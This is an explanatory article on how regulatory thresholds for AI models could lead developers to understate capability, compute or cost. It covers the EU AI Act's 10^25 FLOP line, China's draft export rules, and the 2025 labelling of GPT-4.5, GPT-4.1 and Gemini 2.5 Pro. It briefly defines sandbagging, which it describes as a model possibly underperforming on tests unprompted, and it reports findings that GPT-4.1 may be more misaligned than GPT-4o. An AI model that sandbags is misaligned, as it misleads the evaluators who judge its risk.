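# Capability understatement in AI model releases: how regulatory thresholds could shape what developers disclose

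## What thresholds measure, and how a model can end up below one

Capability understatement is the presentation of an artificial intelligence (AI) model as less capable, smaller or less costly to train than its developer has reason to believe it is. The issue arises because a growing number of laws, export controls and company policies place extra duties on developers whose models cross a threshold. These developers may have to notify an authority, apply for a licence or add safeguards before release. Most of those duties do not apply to models below the threshold, and in most of these schemes the developer measures its own model.

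### What a release makes public

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a training process adjusts until the model produces useful output. A developer releases a model by giving outsiders access to it, either through the developer's own app and programming interface or by publishing the parameters as open weights, which anyone can download and run. The release announcement gives prices and scores on standard tests. Most large developers also publish a system card, or model card, which reports their tests for dangerous abilities, the risks they found and their safeguards. A rule-out is a statement in the card that the model does not reach a given level of danger.

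A statement about a model's strength in these documents reaches readers with opposite interests. Customers read the documents to decide what to buy, investors to judge the company, rivals to see how far behind they are, and regulators to decide whether a rule applies.

Companies keep private much of the information that would answer the regulators' question. For a closed model, outsiders usually see neither the parameter count nor the amount of training, and they rarely see how unreleased versions scored. Open weights help only partly. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a newsletter's analysis of Chinese export policy, points out that China's leading developers mostly publish their weights but keep training data and training code private. Outsiders can count the parameters of such a model, but to estimate how much computation went into training it, they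 have to guess how much data was used.

The developer is also the first to know which side of a compute threshold its model will fall on, and can usually tell before training begins. *Recital 112* of the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, notes that training takes considerable planning and that developers allocate computing resources upfront.

### Four kinds of line

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations.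 At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 5,300 chips ten weeks, and longer in practice because chips seldom reach their rated speed.

Regulators count the arithmetic used to train a model, known as compute, because it is related to what the model can do. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between compute and a model's error on prediction tasks, and lower error tends to come with more ability, including ability that someone could misuse. Each of these relationships is only approximate. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, and they recommend it only as a first filter, with tests of the model itself determining which safeguards it needs. They still prefer it to the alternatives because a developer can calculate it easily before training and a cloud provider can help verify it.

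Because compute is only a loose measure of ability, a capable model can fall below a compute threshold without any dishonesty by its developer. As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given level of ability, so a model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP today can do what once took far more compute. But training runs are also growing, which pushes models over thresholds. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer who has just crossed 10^25 FLOP would reach 10^26 about twenty months later.

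A model's size is its number of parameters. In October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed requiring an export licence for the core technology of models with at least 2 trillion parameters. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) names Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as models of that size. The count covers total parameters, but many large models use only a fraction of them, called active parameters, to process each piece of text (token). The name of one Qwen model, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, gives both numbers, 2.4 trillion total and 95 billion active. Training it takes roughly one twenty-fifth of the arithmetic per token that a model using all 2.4 trillion would need. Such a model can therefore fall below a compute threshold even though it exceeds a size threshold.

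A laboratory could avoid a size threshold by choosing a parameter count just under it, as ChinaTalk points out. Parameter count also tracks ability poorly. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, released GLM-5.4 in November 2026 with a base of 750 billion parameters and claimed that a new design let it match models with two to three trillion, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If the company's claim about its own product holds up, a model well under half the Chinese limit performs like models above that limit.

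Rank compares a model with its competitors. The same Chinese draft covers any model in the global top ten on public evaluations, which may measure overall performance, volume of use, safety or training efficiency, among other things. A developer cannot compute its model's rank without information about other models, and the rank can change when a competitor releases a new one. The law firm Akin notes in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) that the rank at the time of export determines whether the rule applies, so an unchanged model could need a licence in March but not in June.

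Thresholds based on dangerous capability are the closest to what regulators worry about and the hardest to measure a model against. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI have published safety frameworks that set out levels of ability, for example in cyberattack or in helping with biological weapons, and the safeguards each level requires. The company runs the tests and judges the results. Governments have begun to set such thresholds too. According to Akin's summary, the Chinese draft would require a licence to export AI technology that finds software vulnerabilities well enough to meet specified benchmarks, and would ban the export of certain tools that generate malicious code.

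The table gives the main lines in force or proposed in December 2026.

| Line | Status | Duty above the line | Who measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: more than 10^25 FLOP | In force | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Developer; the Commission can also designate a model itself |
| California's SB 53: 10^26 FLOP | In force | Publish safety information and report serious incidents | Developer |
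| China's draft catalogue: 10^26 FLOP, 2 trillion parameters or a global top-ten rank | Proposed; interim registration in force since 16 October 2026 | Licence to export core technology such as weights | Exporter, with outside rankings for the top-ten test |
| China's draft catalogue: vulnerability discovery at specified benchmarks | Proposed; interim registration as above | Licence to export | Exporter |
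| Developers' safety frameworks: named levels of dangerous capability | Company policy | Stronger safeguards | Developer, sometimes with outside testers |

The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 also set a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, for the export of model weights. The government never enforced it and formally rescinded it with a rule in November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

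The last column of the table matters most for understatement. In China, exporters must judge for themselves whether a technology falls under the registration duty, according to the ministry's official questions and answers, which the Chinese news site IT之家 reprinted in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). In the EU, a developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the test or learning that it will. The developer may then argue that the classification should not apply, as the European Commission's *Article 52* explains. That gives a company a lawful opportunity, and a motive, to present its model as less capable than its training compute would suggest. But the Commission can also designate a model that nobody notified, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. The criteria listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* include parameters and training data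 as well as compute, so a model measured at 9 × 10^24 FLOP is not guaranteed an exemption.

### Four responses to a line, and honest error

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly above the European threshold. It could instead train a smaller model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and report that figure truthfully. It could also train the planned model and either falsely report 9 × 10^24 FLOP or publish no figure. If a new rule were about to take effect, it could release the model the week before.

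Only the false report is understatement in the strict sense. Training the smaller model is threshold design, because the model really does fall below the line and the developer describes it accurately. One purpose of a threshold is to exempt smaller models, though critics may dislike the developer's motive. Heim and Koessler count compute as fairly resistant to circumvention because a developer who cuts it will generally end up with a weaker model that poses less risk. Their argument doesn't apply to a developer who uses the compute and then undercounts it.

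*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) addresses that gap. A developer can leave out the data it generated with another model, the training branches it discarded, or the larger "teacher" model whose outputs it used to train the final one, a method known as distillation. Each omission is defensible under some definition, and together they can shrink the total a great deal. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. That figure left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model that served as V3's teacher. They call the accounting myopic and the apparent cost misleadingly low.

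DeepSeek's number is a borderline case of understatement. Casper and colleagues themselves describe it as a figure for direct costs, and a reader who knew that would not have been misled about what it covered. A number that is true under a narrow definition becomes an understatement when the developer offers it, or lets it stand, as the answer to a wider question. The line between the narrow and wider questions is partly a matter of convention, and experts disagree about where to draw it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends counting only end-to-end training, without recomputed steps or discarded branches. Heim and Koessler suggest following its guidance, but Casper and colleagues think it would open loopholes. Until a law settles the point, two people counting honestly could place the same model on different sides of a threshold.

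Strategic disclosure means choosing what to say about a model, and when, for its effect on regulators, rivals or buyers. Timing and withholding are both forms of it. The Chinese draft exempts technology that is already public, which ChinaTalk sees as an incentive to rush out large models before the rule becomes final, something a developer could do without lying. Release dates are poor evidence of motive, however. Z.AI planned its next flagship, GLM-5.5, at roughly 3 trillion parameters and missed its November date. The people who spoke to The Business Times blamed American developers' measures against distillation, rather than the proposed size limit an observer might suspect, and said that new US limits on computing power could delay the model further.

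Withholding information about a model can be ordinary commercial secrecy or a breach of the law, depending on who it is withheld from. A company that leaves its parameter count out of a press release is keeping a trade secret, but it breaks a legal duty if it withholds its training compute from the European Commission after crossing 10^25 FLOP. In neither case has the company described the model as weaker than it is, though readers may guess at the missing information in a way that suits the company.

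All four responses are deliberate, but a model can also look weak by accident. Scores on a dangerous-capability test depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools or further training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after the main training run can be equivalent to as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. A team that tests an early version, without the tools that users will later attach, can therefore report in good faith a score that badly understates what the model can do. Deliberate underperformance on a test is called sandbagging, whether the developer arranges it or the model does it unprompted. The two kinds of low score look the same, and outsiders can seldom tell them apart because they would need to know what the developer knew.

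### When understating pays

A simple condition captures the incentive. Understating pays when

cost of the duty avoided > lost sales and prestige + (chance of detection × penalty).

Suppose, using invented figures, that the duty would cost a developer 40 in paperwork, testing and delay. Understating the model's capabilities would cost it 25 in lost sales and prestige, plus a penalty of 50 if discovered. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected cost of understating is 25 + 5 = 30, which is less than the cost of complying. With a 40% chance, it is 25 + 20 = 45, which is more. The two costs are equal at 30%. If lost sales came to more than 40, understating would cost more than complying even with no chance of detection.

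A developer that uses threshold design, building a model to stay below a threshold, risks no penalty because there is no violation to detect. It weighs the cost of complying with the duties above the threshold against the sales it would lose by releasing a weaker model. Withholding the figure that the threshold measures can cost even less where no law requires the developer to disclose it.

The size of the lost-sales term depends on who hears the low claim. A poor score in a launch announcement puts customers off, but a low compute figure in a filing loses no sales as long as the filing stays confidential. The condition is therefore easiest to meet for quantities that buyers do not care about, and harder to meet for the abilities they pay for. Whether the condition is met also depends on how heavy the duty is in practice. China's ministry said that exports of open-source AI technology would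 get automatic licences, granted more or less on filing. If that works as described, a developer who publishes its weights would gain little by staying under the limit.

The chance of detection can only be guessed. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) bases its advice to regulators on two assumptions, which it presents as open to challenge: developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, and regulators have limited expertise and access to information. If these assumptions hold, detection is unlikely and the condition is easier to satisfy. Even when satisfied, the condition establishes only a motive. It also treats a company as a single decision-maker, when in practice a false figure has to pass through engineers and lawyers who may object or leak information.

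Developers usually have a strong commercial incentive to exaggerate most quantities rather than understate them, because big claims help them win sales and investment. The Straits Times reported that Alibaba announced plans in September 2026 for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, when size was a selling point. Z.AI boasted about GLM-5.4 weeks after China had proposed to control models in the global top ten, although a developer worried mainly about that threshold had good reason to keep quiet.

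Cost and compute are the exception because a low number makes the developer look good. A developer that reports building a strong model for under $6 million is telling investors that it is efficient and rivals that their spending is wasteful. In the invented example, if the low figure won sales worth 10 instead of losing 25, understating would be worthwhile even at a 40% chance of detection, with a gain of 40 against an expected loss of 10. It would be worthwhile even without regulation. A suspiciously low compute figure is therefore weak evidence that a developer was trying to avoid a threshold.

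### Three grades of evidence

Because intent is hard to establish, it matters what evidence supports each claim about a release. A claim is documented when it rests on something anyone can check, such as the text of a rule, a developer's statement, a filing, or a test result that others can repeat. It is inferred by critics when someone argues from such facts to a conclusion, usually about motive, that the facts alone do not establish. It is merely possible when the incentive exists and the facts are consistent with the claim, but nobody has produced evidence that the incentive influenced anyone.

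The grades apply to individual claims, so a single case can include all three. For DeepSeek-V3, it is documented that the reported figure was under $6 million and that it left out the cost of the teacher model. Casper and colleagues reasonably infer that the figure misled people. It is only possible that DeepSeek chose its method of counting to stay clear of a regulatory threshold, since a wish to look efficient explains the number equally well.

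Evidence can also come from comparing many releases. If an unusual number of models fall just below a threshold, a pattern economists call bunching, some developers are probably responding to it. Bunching cannot show which developers responded, or whether they built smaller models or misreported larger ones. Few companies train models near these thresholds, so a small cluster is weak evidence. Two developers with figures just under 10^25 FLOP could easily be chance, though ten would be striking.

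## "Not a frontier model": GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025

Between February and April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1, which it said were not "frontier" models, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called "experimental". No law at the time required either company to publish a safety report, but both had made voluntary promises about the safety of their leading models. The labels affected how much the companies had to publish because the promises left them room to decide which models counted.

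### The promises, and a US rule that had lapsed

"Frontier" is a loose term for the leading edge of AI development. In July 2023, Google, OpenAI and several other developers made a pledge at the White House to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the state of the art at the time, as Fortune (2025) summarised it. The pledge listed GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 as examples of the existing frontier. It covers nearly every leading model released since then if new models are compared with those of July 2023, but if each is compared with the best model available on its release date, a company can release a strong second-best model without having to publish a report.

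The other promises are in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which Google and OpenAI also signed. The companies agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models before deploying them, to consider outside tests where appropriate, and to be open with the public about how they did so. The law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) describes the commitments as voluntary and frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced AI models". That definition is based on capability and doesn't mention size. The commitments set no deadline for a safety report.

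The United States briefly had a binding rule. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the Commerce Department about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, about five weeks before GPT-4.5 came out. Even if the order had still been in force, it would have required a report to officials rather than a public document.

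### GPT-4.5: a label that lasted a few hours

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and its system card on 27 February 2025. In the card's first version, OpenAI (2025) wrote that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model, but it is OpenAI's largest LLM" (large language model). Its reasons were that GPT-4.5 had no new frontier capabilities compared with OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and that it scored below three of them (o1, o3-mini and deep research) on most tests of dangerous capability.

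OpenAI deleted the line within hours. Kahn (2025) reported the deletion in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* and described the reasons as unclear. The company also removed a claim that GPT-4.5 was more than ten times as computationally efficient as GPT-4, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4.5 Feels Like a Letdown But It's OpenAI's Biggest Bet Yet*. The introduction on the web page for OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* still describes the model as the company's "largest and most knowledgeable model yet". OpenAI declined to disclose the model's size or the computing resources used to train it, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025).

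In *On GPT-4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the label because some of OpenAI's safety commitments apply only to frontier models. He credited the philosopher Toby Ord with spotting the problem. In December 2023, for example, OpenAI said it would evaluate its frontier models at every doubling of "effective compute", a measure that combines the scale of training with improvements in method. Mowshowitz asked the company to confirm that GPT-4.5 was a frontier model, and to automatically classify as frontier any future model trained with more compute than its predecessors. But he accepted OpenAI's judgement that GPT-4.5 brought no new risks.

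As far as can be checked, OpenAI did the usual safety work on GPT-4.5 despite labeling it "not a frontier model." OpenAI reported that it ran its dangerous-capability tests throughout training and again on the finished model. It gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, a week with an earlier version, and it published the results in the card. Its internal Safety Advisory Group rated the model medium risk overall. OpenAI carried out these tests and then withdrew the label, which suggests it wasn't using the label to avoid them. The critics' concern makes more sense if it is about precedent, because OpenAI could apply the same wording to a later model and publish nothing.

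OpenAI had commercial reasons to play the model down. Two former employees told Kahn that OpenAI had meant it to be GPT-5, but that it never showed the broad jump in ability that the name would have implied. OpenAI charged 15 to 30 times as much for it as for GPT-4o, its existing general-purpose model, and chief executive Sam Altman warned that it "won't crush benchmarks". OpenAI may therefore have told readers it was not a frontier model to lower their expectations. It may then have deleted the sentence because customers had seen it alongside the high price, which is roughly The Algorithmic Bridge's explanation. Nobody has produced evidence that a regulatory threshold played any part.

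### Largest or best?

OpenAI may have applied the label innocently, using "frontier" to mean best performance rather than largest size. The Seoul definition and the test results both support this reading. Given twelve attempts at each task, GPT-4.5 solved 53% of high-school-level hacking exercises but only 2% of professional ones. In METR's quick experiments on autonomous work and AI research, it performed between GPT-4o and o1.

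However, GPT-4.5 did well on PersonQA, a set of factual questions about people. It answered 78% correctly, compared with 55% for o1 and 28% for GPT-4o. OpenAI also used the word "frontier" in another sense in the same card, describing the model's training under the heading "Pushing the frontier of unsupervised learning". Unsupervised learning is the stage in which a model learns patterns from a very large amount of text, and GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's biggest effort of that kind. Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* that the model was a frontier model because the public had never been able to try a bigger one.

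Whether the definition rests on performance or compute matters for safety because further training can make a model more capable. In its launch post, OpenAI described models like GPT-4.5 as a stronger foundation for reasoning and for agents that use tools. In the card, it called its dangerous-capability results a lower bound that better prompting or extra training might exceed. A definition based on launch-day performance would therefore leave out a model with much unused potential, while one based on compute would include it.

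Lambert estimated, without figures from OpenAI, that GPT-4.5 used roughly ten times the training compute of GPT-4. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10^25 operations, which would place GPT-4.5 near 2 × 10^26, twice the revoked US threshold. If these estimates are roughly right, the US rule would have covered GPT-4.5 regardless of its benchmark scores. The rule may have applied while the model was being trained, since both Lambert and Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had finished it long before release. Training compute is also an imperfect guide to capability, since GPT-5, released in August 2025, performed better than GPT-4.5 but probably took less compute to train.

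OpenAI most likely meant performance, since it explained the label in those terms in the next sentence. The label is therefore defensible as a description of GPT-4.5's reasoning ability, but it describes the model's scale poorly. OpenAI disclosed that scale in relative terms alongside the label, stating in the original card that this was the largest model it had made. That is hard to call understatement, even if the wording was careless for a company whose safety promises depended on the word "frontier".

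### GPT-4.1: no system card

On 14 April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers without a system card. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that the model would not get a separate system card because it was not a frontier model. This time, OpenAI openly used the label to decide what to disclose.

In May, when OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, wrote that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and was not more intelligent than o3, the company's leading reasoning model. His explanation fits the performance reading better than anything OpenAI wrote about GPT-4.5, but whether GPT-4.1 needed a report depends on which model it is compared with. OpenAI had promoted it as a substantial improvement on GPT-4o, and reported in its launch post that paid graders preferred GPT-4.1's websites to GPT-4o's 80% of the time. Under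 the stricter reading of the White House pledge, OpenAI owed a report on any model that clearly surpassed GPT-4, while the looser reading let it exempt GPT-4.1 because o3 was better.

Critics saw a gap in safety information as well as a broken promise. According to a copy of Wikipedia's article *GPT 4.1*, Mowshowitz praised the smaller GPT-4.1 mini but faulted OpenAI for too little safety testing and said he hated the precedent. The article also reports that a team led by Owain Evans of Oxford University and another at the security start-up SplxAI independently found evidence that GPT-4.1 could be more misaligned than GPT-4o, or more prone to behave in ways its developer did not intend.

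If those findings are right, they show a weakness in using "frontier" to decide which models get a report. A model can be less intelligent than the best one available and still behave worse than the model it replaces. A system card might not have caught the problem, since developers choose their own tests, but it would have given outsiders a baseline to compare with their own results.

GPT-4.1 is not a clear case of understatement. Nobody has shown that the model was stronger than OpenAI claimed, and the company advertised the abilities that customers would pay for. OpenAI may have withheld the system card for strategic reasons, but a wish to save staff time on a mid-range product would explain the decision just as well.

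### Gemini 2.5 Pro: "experimental" and the missing report

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as its most capable model yet and claimed that it "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins". It released the model without a model card, even though the model was, in Fortune's judgement, almost certainly within the scope of the White House pledge. Google cannot defend this by distinguishing its best model from its largest, because it presented Gemini 2.5 Pro as a leading model.

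Google explained that this was an experimental release. Tulsee Doshi, who led product development for Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that Google used such limited releases to collect feedback before full launch. She said that Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card when the model became generally available. But by then Google had opened the experimental version to all users of its Gemini app, including those with free accounts.

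Google published the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after release. Its eight pages included only a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with detailed evaluations, which reported significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. The document mentioned outside testers without naming them. Both documents came out before the model became generally available in June, earlier than Google had promised, but too late for early users who wanted to know about those improvements before using the model.

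Four months later the delay became a political dispute in Britain. Nolan reported on 29 August that 60 UK lawmakers had signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating its safety commitments (*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, 2025). The activist group PauseAI organised and published the letter. The signatories asked the company to clarify its commitments on deployment and on cooperation with government testing, and to set a specific timetable for its safety evaluations (MLex, *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers*, 2025).

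Google DeepMind replied that it was meeting its public commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had examined Gemini 2.5. But by its own account, the company shared the model with the institute only after the public release.

Whether Google broke the Seoul commitments depends largely on what counts as deployment. The companies promised to assess risks before deploying a model, and Google says it did. They did not promise to publish on launch day, and one argument against requiring this is that a fixed deadline could lead staff to rush the evaluations. A report a month late would be tolerable if the testing behind it was complete at release. Critics inferred from the late report and the institute's late access that the testing was incomplete, but neither proves it. Google can't easily claim that the "experimental" label postponed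 its duty to assess the model, since millions of people could use it.

Google's late release of the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card is strategic disclosure at most. The delay may have suited Google as it competed with rivals, but there is no evidence that it timed the card to influence a regulator. Google also boasted about the model, which would have been a poor way to avoid attention.

### The labels in 2026

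OpenAI's more recent documents put more emphasis on tested levels of danger. Its March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking describes the model in terms of "High capability" in cybersecurity. OpenAI's safety framework defines this level, so it is easier to check than a claim about the frontier. GPT-4.1 remained available after the argument about its missing system card. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but announced no change for developers, who could keep building products with it.

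Google has continued to release leading models before they are generally available. It launched Gemini 3 Pro as a "preview" in November 2025, but this time it published a model card at launch, which suggests that a preview label need not delay safety information.

Developers also have less freedom to decide what counts as a "frontier model" than they did in early 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines the term by training compute, so a developer whose model exceeds the threshold cannot avoid the law's duties by saying that it offers a better model.

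## The EU's 10^25 line and the counting of training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. Lawmakers kept this number when they amended the Act in July 2026, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* confirms. OpenAI could justify not publishing a system card for GPT-4.1 by calling it "not a frontier model", but the EU rule applies regardless of what a developer calls its model, although the developer still counts the compute.

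### Above and below the line

The EU regulates general-purpose models in two tiers. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally falls in the lower tier if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its developer must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models in the upper tier, which begins at 10^25 FLOP, have heavier duties.

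Developers of open-weight models have an extra reason to stay in the lower tier. The Act exempts free and open-source models from the technical documentation requirement if they meet certain conditions, unless they are classed as models with systemic risk. An open model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have no compliance file on its training, while a closed model trained with the same compute must have one that the Commission's AI Office can ask to see.

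A developer must estimate its compute before it starts the main training run. If the estimate is over the line, the developer has two weeks to submit a notification, and it must report the figure to two significant digits (2.3 × 10^25, for example) and explain its method. If the estimate is under the line, the developer must keep tracking the total while it develops the model, because later training can push it over.

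A developer that contests the classification can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced models, and the European Commission invites benchmark results in support. These results can be forecasts, since the model may not exist yet, and only the developer is well placed to make them. If the finished model turns out stronger than forecast, the Commission would have to work out whether the developer had been cautious, mistaken or dishonest.

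Several features of the procedure limit the damage that understating a model's capabilities can do. The developer bears the burden of proving that its model poses no systemic risk, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none. Even after accepting the developer's case, the Commission can reverse its decision if it learns that the information was misleading or that the facts have changed.

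Some developers whose models cross the line will have a good argument that those models are not among the most advanced. The Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, so the standard rises as the field advances. GPT-4.5 probably took around 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, if outside estimates are right. A developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP a year later could truthfully say that its model was far behind the leaders. The small margin over the line could also help, because the Commission considers how far a model exceeds it.

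The Commission can designate a model that nobody notified in two situations. The first is when a model is below 10^25 FLOP but matches the most advanced models in capabilities or impact. The Commission can then act on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists, and the duties start when it informs the developer. The second is when the developer should have notified the Commission and didn't. The duties then run from the moment the model met the test, and the Commission may also fine the company. A developer that honestly trains a smaller model therefore risks only future obligations, while one that hides a larger model also accumulates violations before it is designated.

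The Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protections, according to the European Commission's text of Article 52. It is unclear whether the Commission has published one. A list would let outsiders see which developers accept that their models are above the line, and check the models it omits against their own compute estimates.

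### Deadlines and enforcement

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers with models already on the European market have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all came out early enough to qualify. The later deadline gave developers a reason to release a large model in July 2025 instead of August. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, five days after the cutoff, so the extra two years evidently did not determine its timetable, though the company may not have been ready sooner.

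The European Commission treats everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run (the main stage of training, on a very large amount of data) as a single model, including versions released years later. It also applies the 2027 deadline to an older model throughout that model's life. On a literal reading, a company could keep improving a base model from early 2025 and claim the 2027 deadline for a far more capable product. The same definition puts developers at a disadvantage when compute is counted, because each round of further training adds to the model's total.

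For the first year, the Commission could not punish developers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, examine models, order changes and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million, which is probably more than it would save by avoiding the paperwork and tests.

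Whether the fine deters anyone also depends on the chance of being caught. The unit that holds the new powers has a staff of 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). It is supported by a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, and the Commission has opened a channel for whistleblowers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. That channel may matter more for compute than for most other duties, since the engineers who ran the training know how many chips they used and for how long.

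The European Commission document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical discussions with developers as the Commission's "first tool of choice" and says that most of the relevant companies have signed a code of practice on systemic risk. A company that has signed has largely accepted that it belongs in the upper tier, so it is less likely to secretly try to stay out of it.

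The AI Office sent its first formal demands for information in late August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models after release, and the other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. Neither covered training compute, according to Mondaq. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. A false answer to such a demand can lead to a fine, so a developer that understated its compute would face a second legal risk if the AI Office asked about it.

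### How to estimate training compute

For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the model does about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. The training software then does about four more operations per active parameter to calculate how each parameter should change.

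Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, 10% below the European line. The developer then has the model write 10 trillion tokens of synthetic data for use in training. Writing needs only the prediction step, at about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 2 × (100 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is now 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the developer has to notify the Commission.

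That result depends on counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the European Commission does. Its general rule is that developers should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. When the synthetic data is private, they must count the compute used to generate all of it, including any they discard. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100.

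The rule on discarded data can determine whether a model is above or below the line. Suppose the developer in the example keeps the best tenth of its synthetic text, a trillion tokens, and trains the model further on it, which adds 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The table shows three ways of adding up the same work, in units of 10^24 FLOP, with the line at 10.

| What the developer counts | Main training | Generating the data | Training on the kept data | Total |
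|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the private synthetic data, as the Commission requires | 9.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 11.6 |
| Only the synthetic data it kept | 9.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| None of the generation, because it published the data | 9.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 9.6 |

The second count breaks the Commission's rule, though an engineer might make that mistake innocently. The third follows the rule, because developers may leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible data. The rationale is that such data may be indistinguishable from other public text, but this is a weak reason to exempt a company that generated the data itself and knows exactly how much compute it used. A developer could use the exemption to get under the line, but it would have to make 10 trillion tokens of training data available to its rivals.

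The Commission also leaves out several other kinds of computing:

- tests of the finished model, including attempts to make it misbehave
- exploratory research and failed experiments that only taught the staff something
- the training of a larger "parent" model from which the developer distilled the new one
- the training of helper models, such as those that score answers during training
- recomputing intermediate results to save memory

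Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's training compute includes the compute used to train any existing parameters that the developer merges into the model or uses as a starting point. The Commission will base its enforcement of the AI Act on these guidelines, but they do not bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The formula in the guidelines uses a model's total parameters, and the Commission offers it only for some dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent large models activate only some of their parameters for each token. The guidelines' more general method counts the operations performed in each training pass, so for these models the calculation uses the number of active parameters. Using the total instead can inflate the result more than tenfold.

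Developers may also estimate compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the hours they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Either method is acceptable if the developer believes its figure is accurate to within 30%. That margin is reasonable for an estimate made before training begins, but wide for a legal threshold. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25. Any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and the 10^25 line could belong to a model that is actually above the line, so a cluster of models in that range would not prove that anyone had misreported.

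### DeepSeek-V3: a plausible figure for a narrow question

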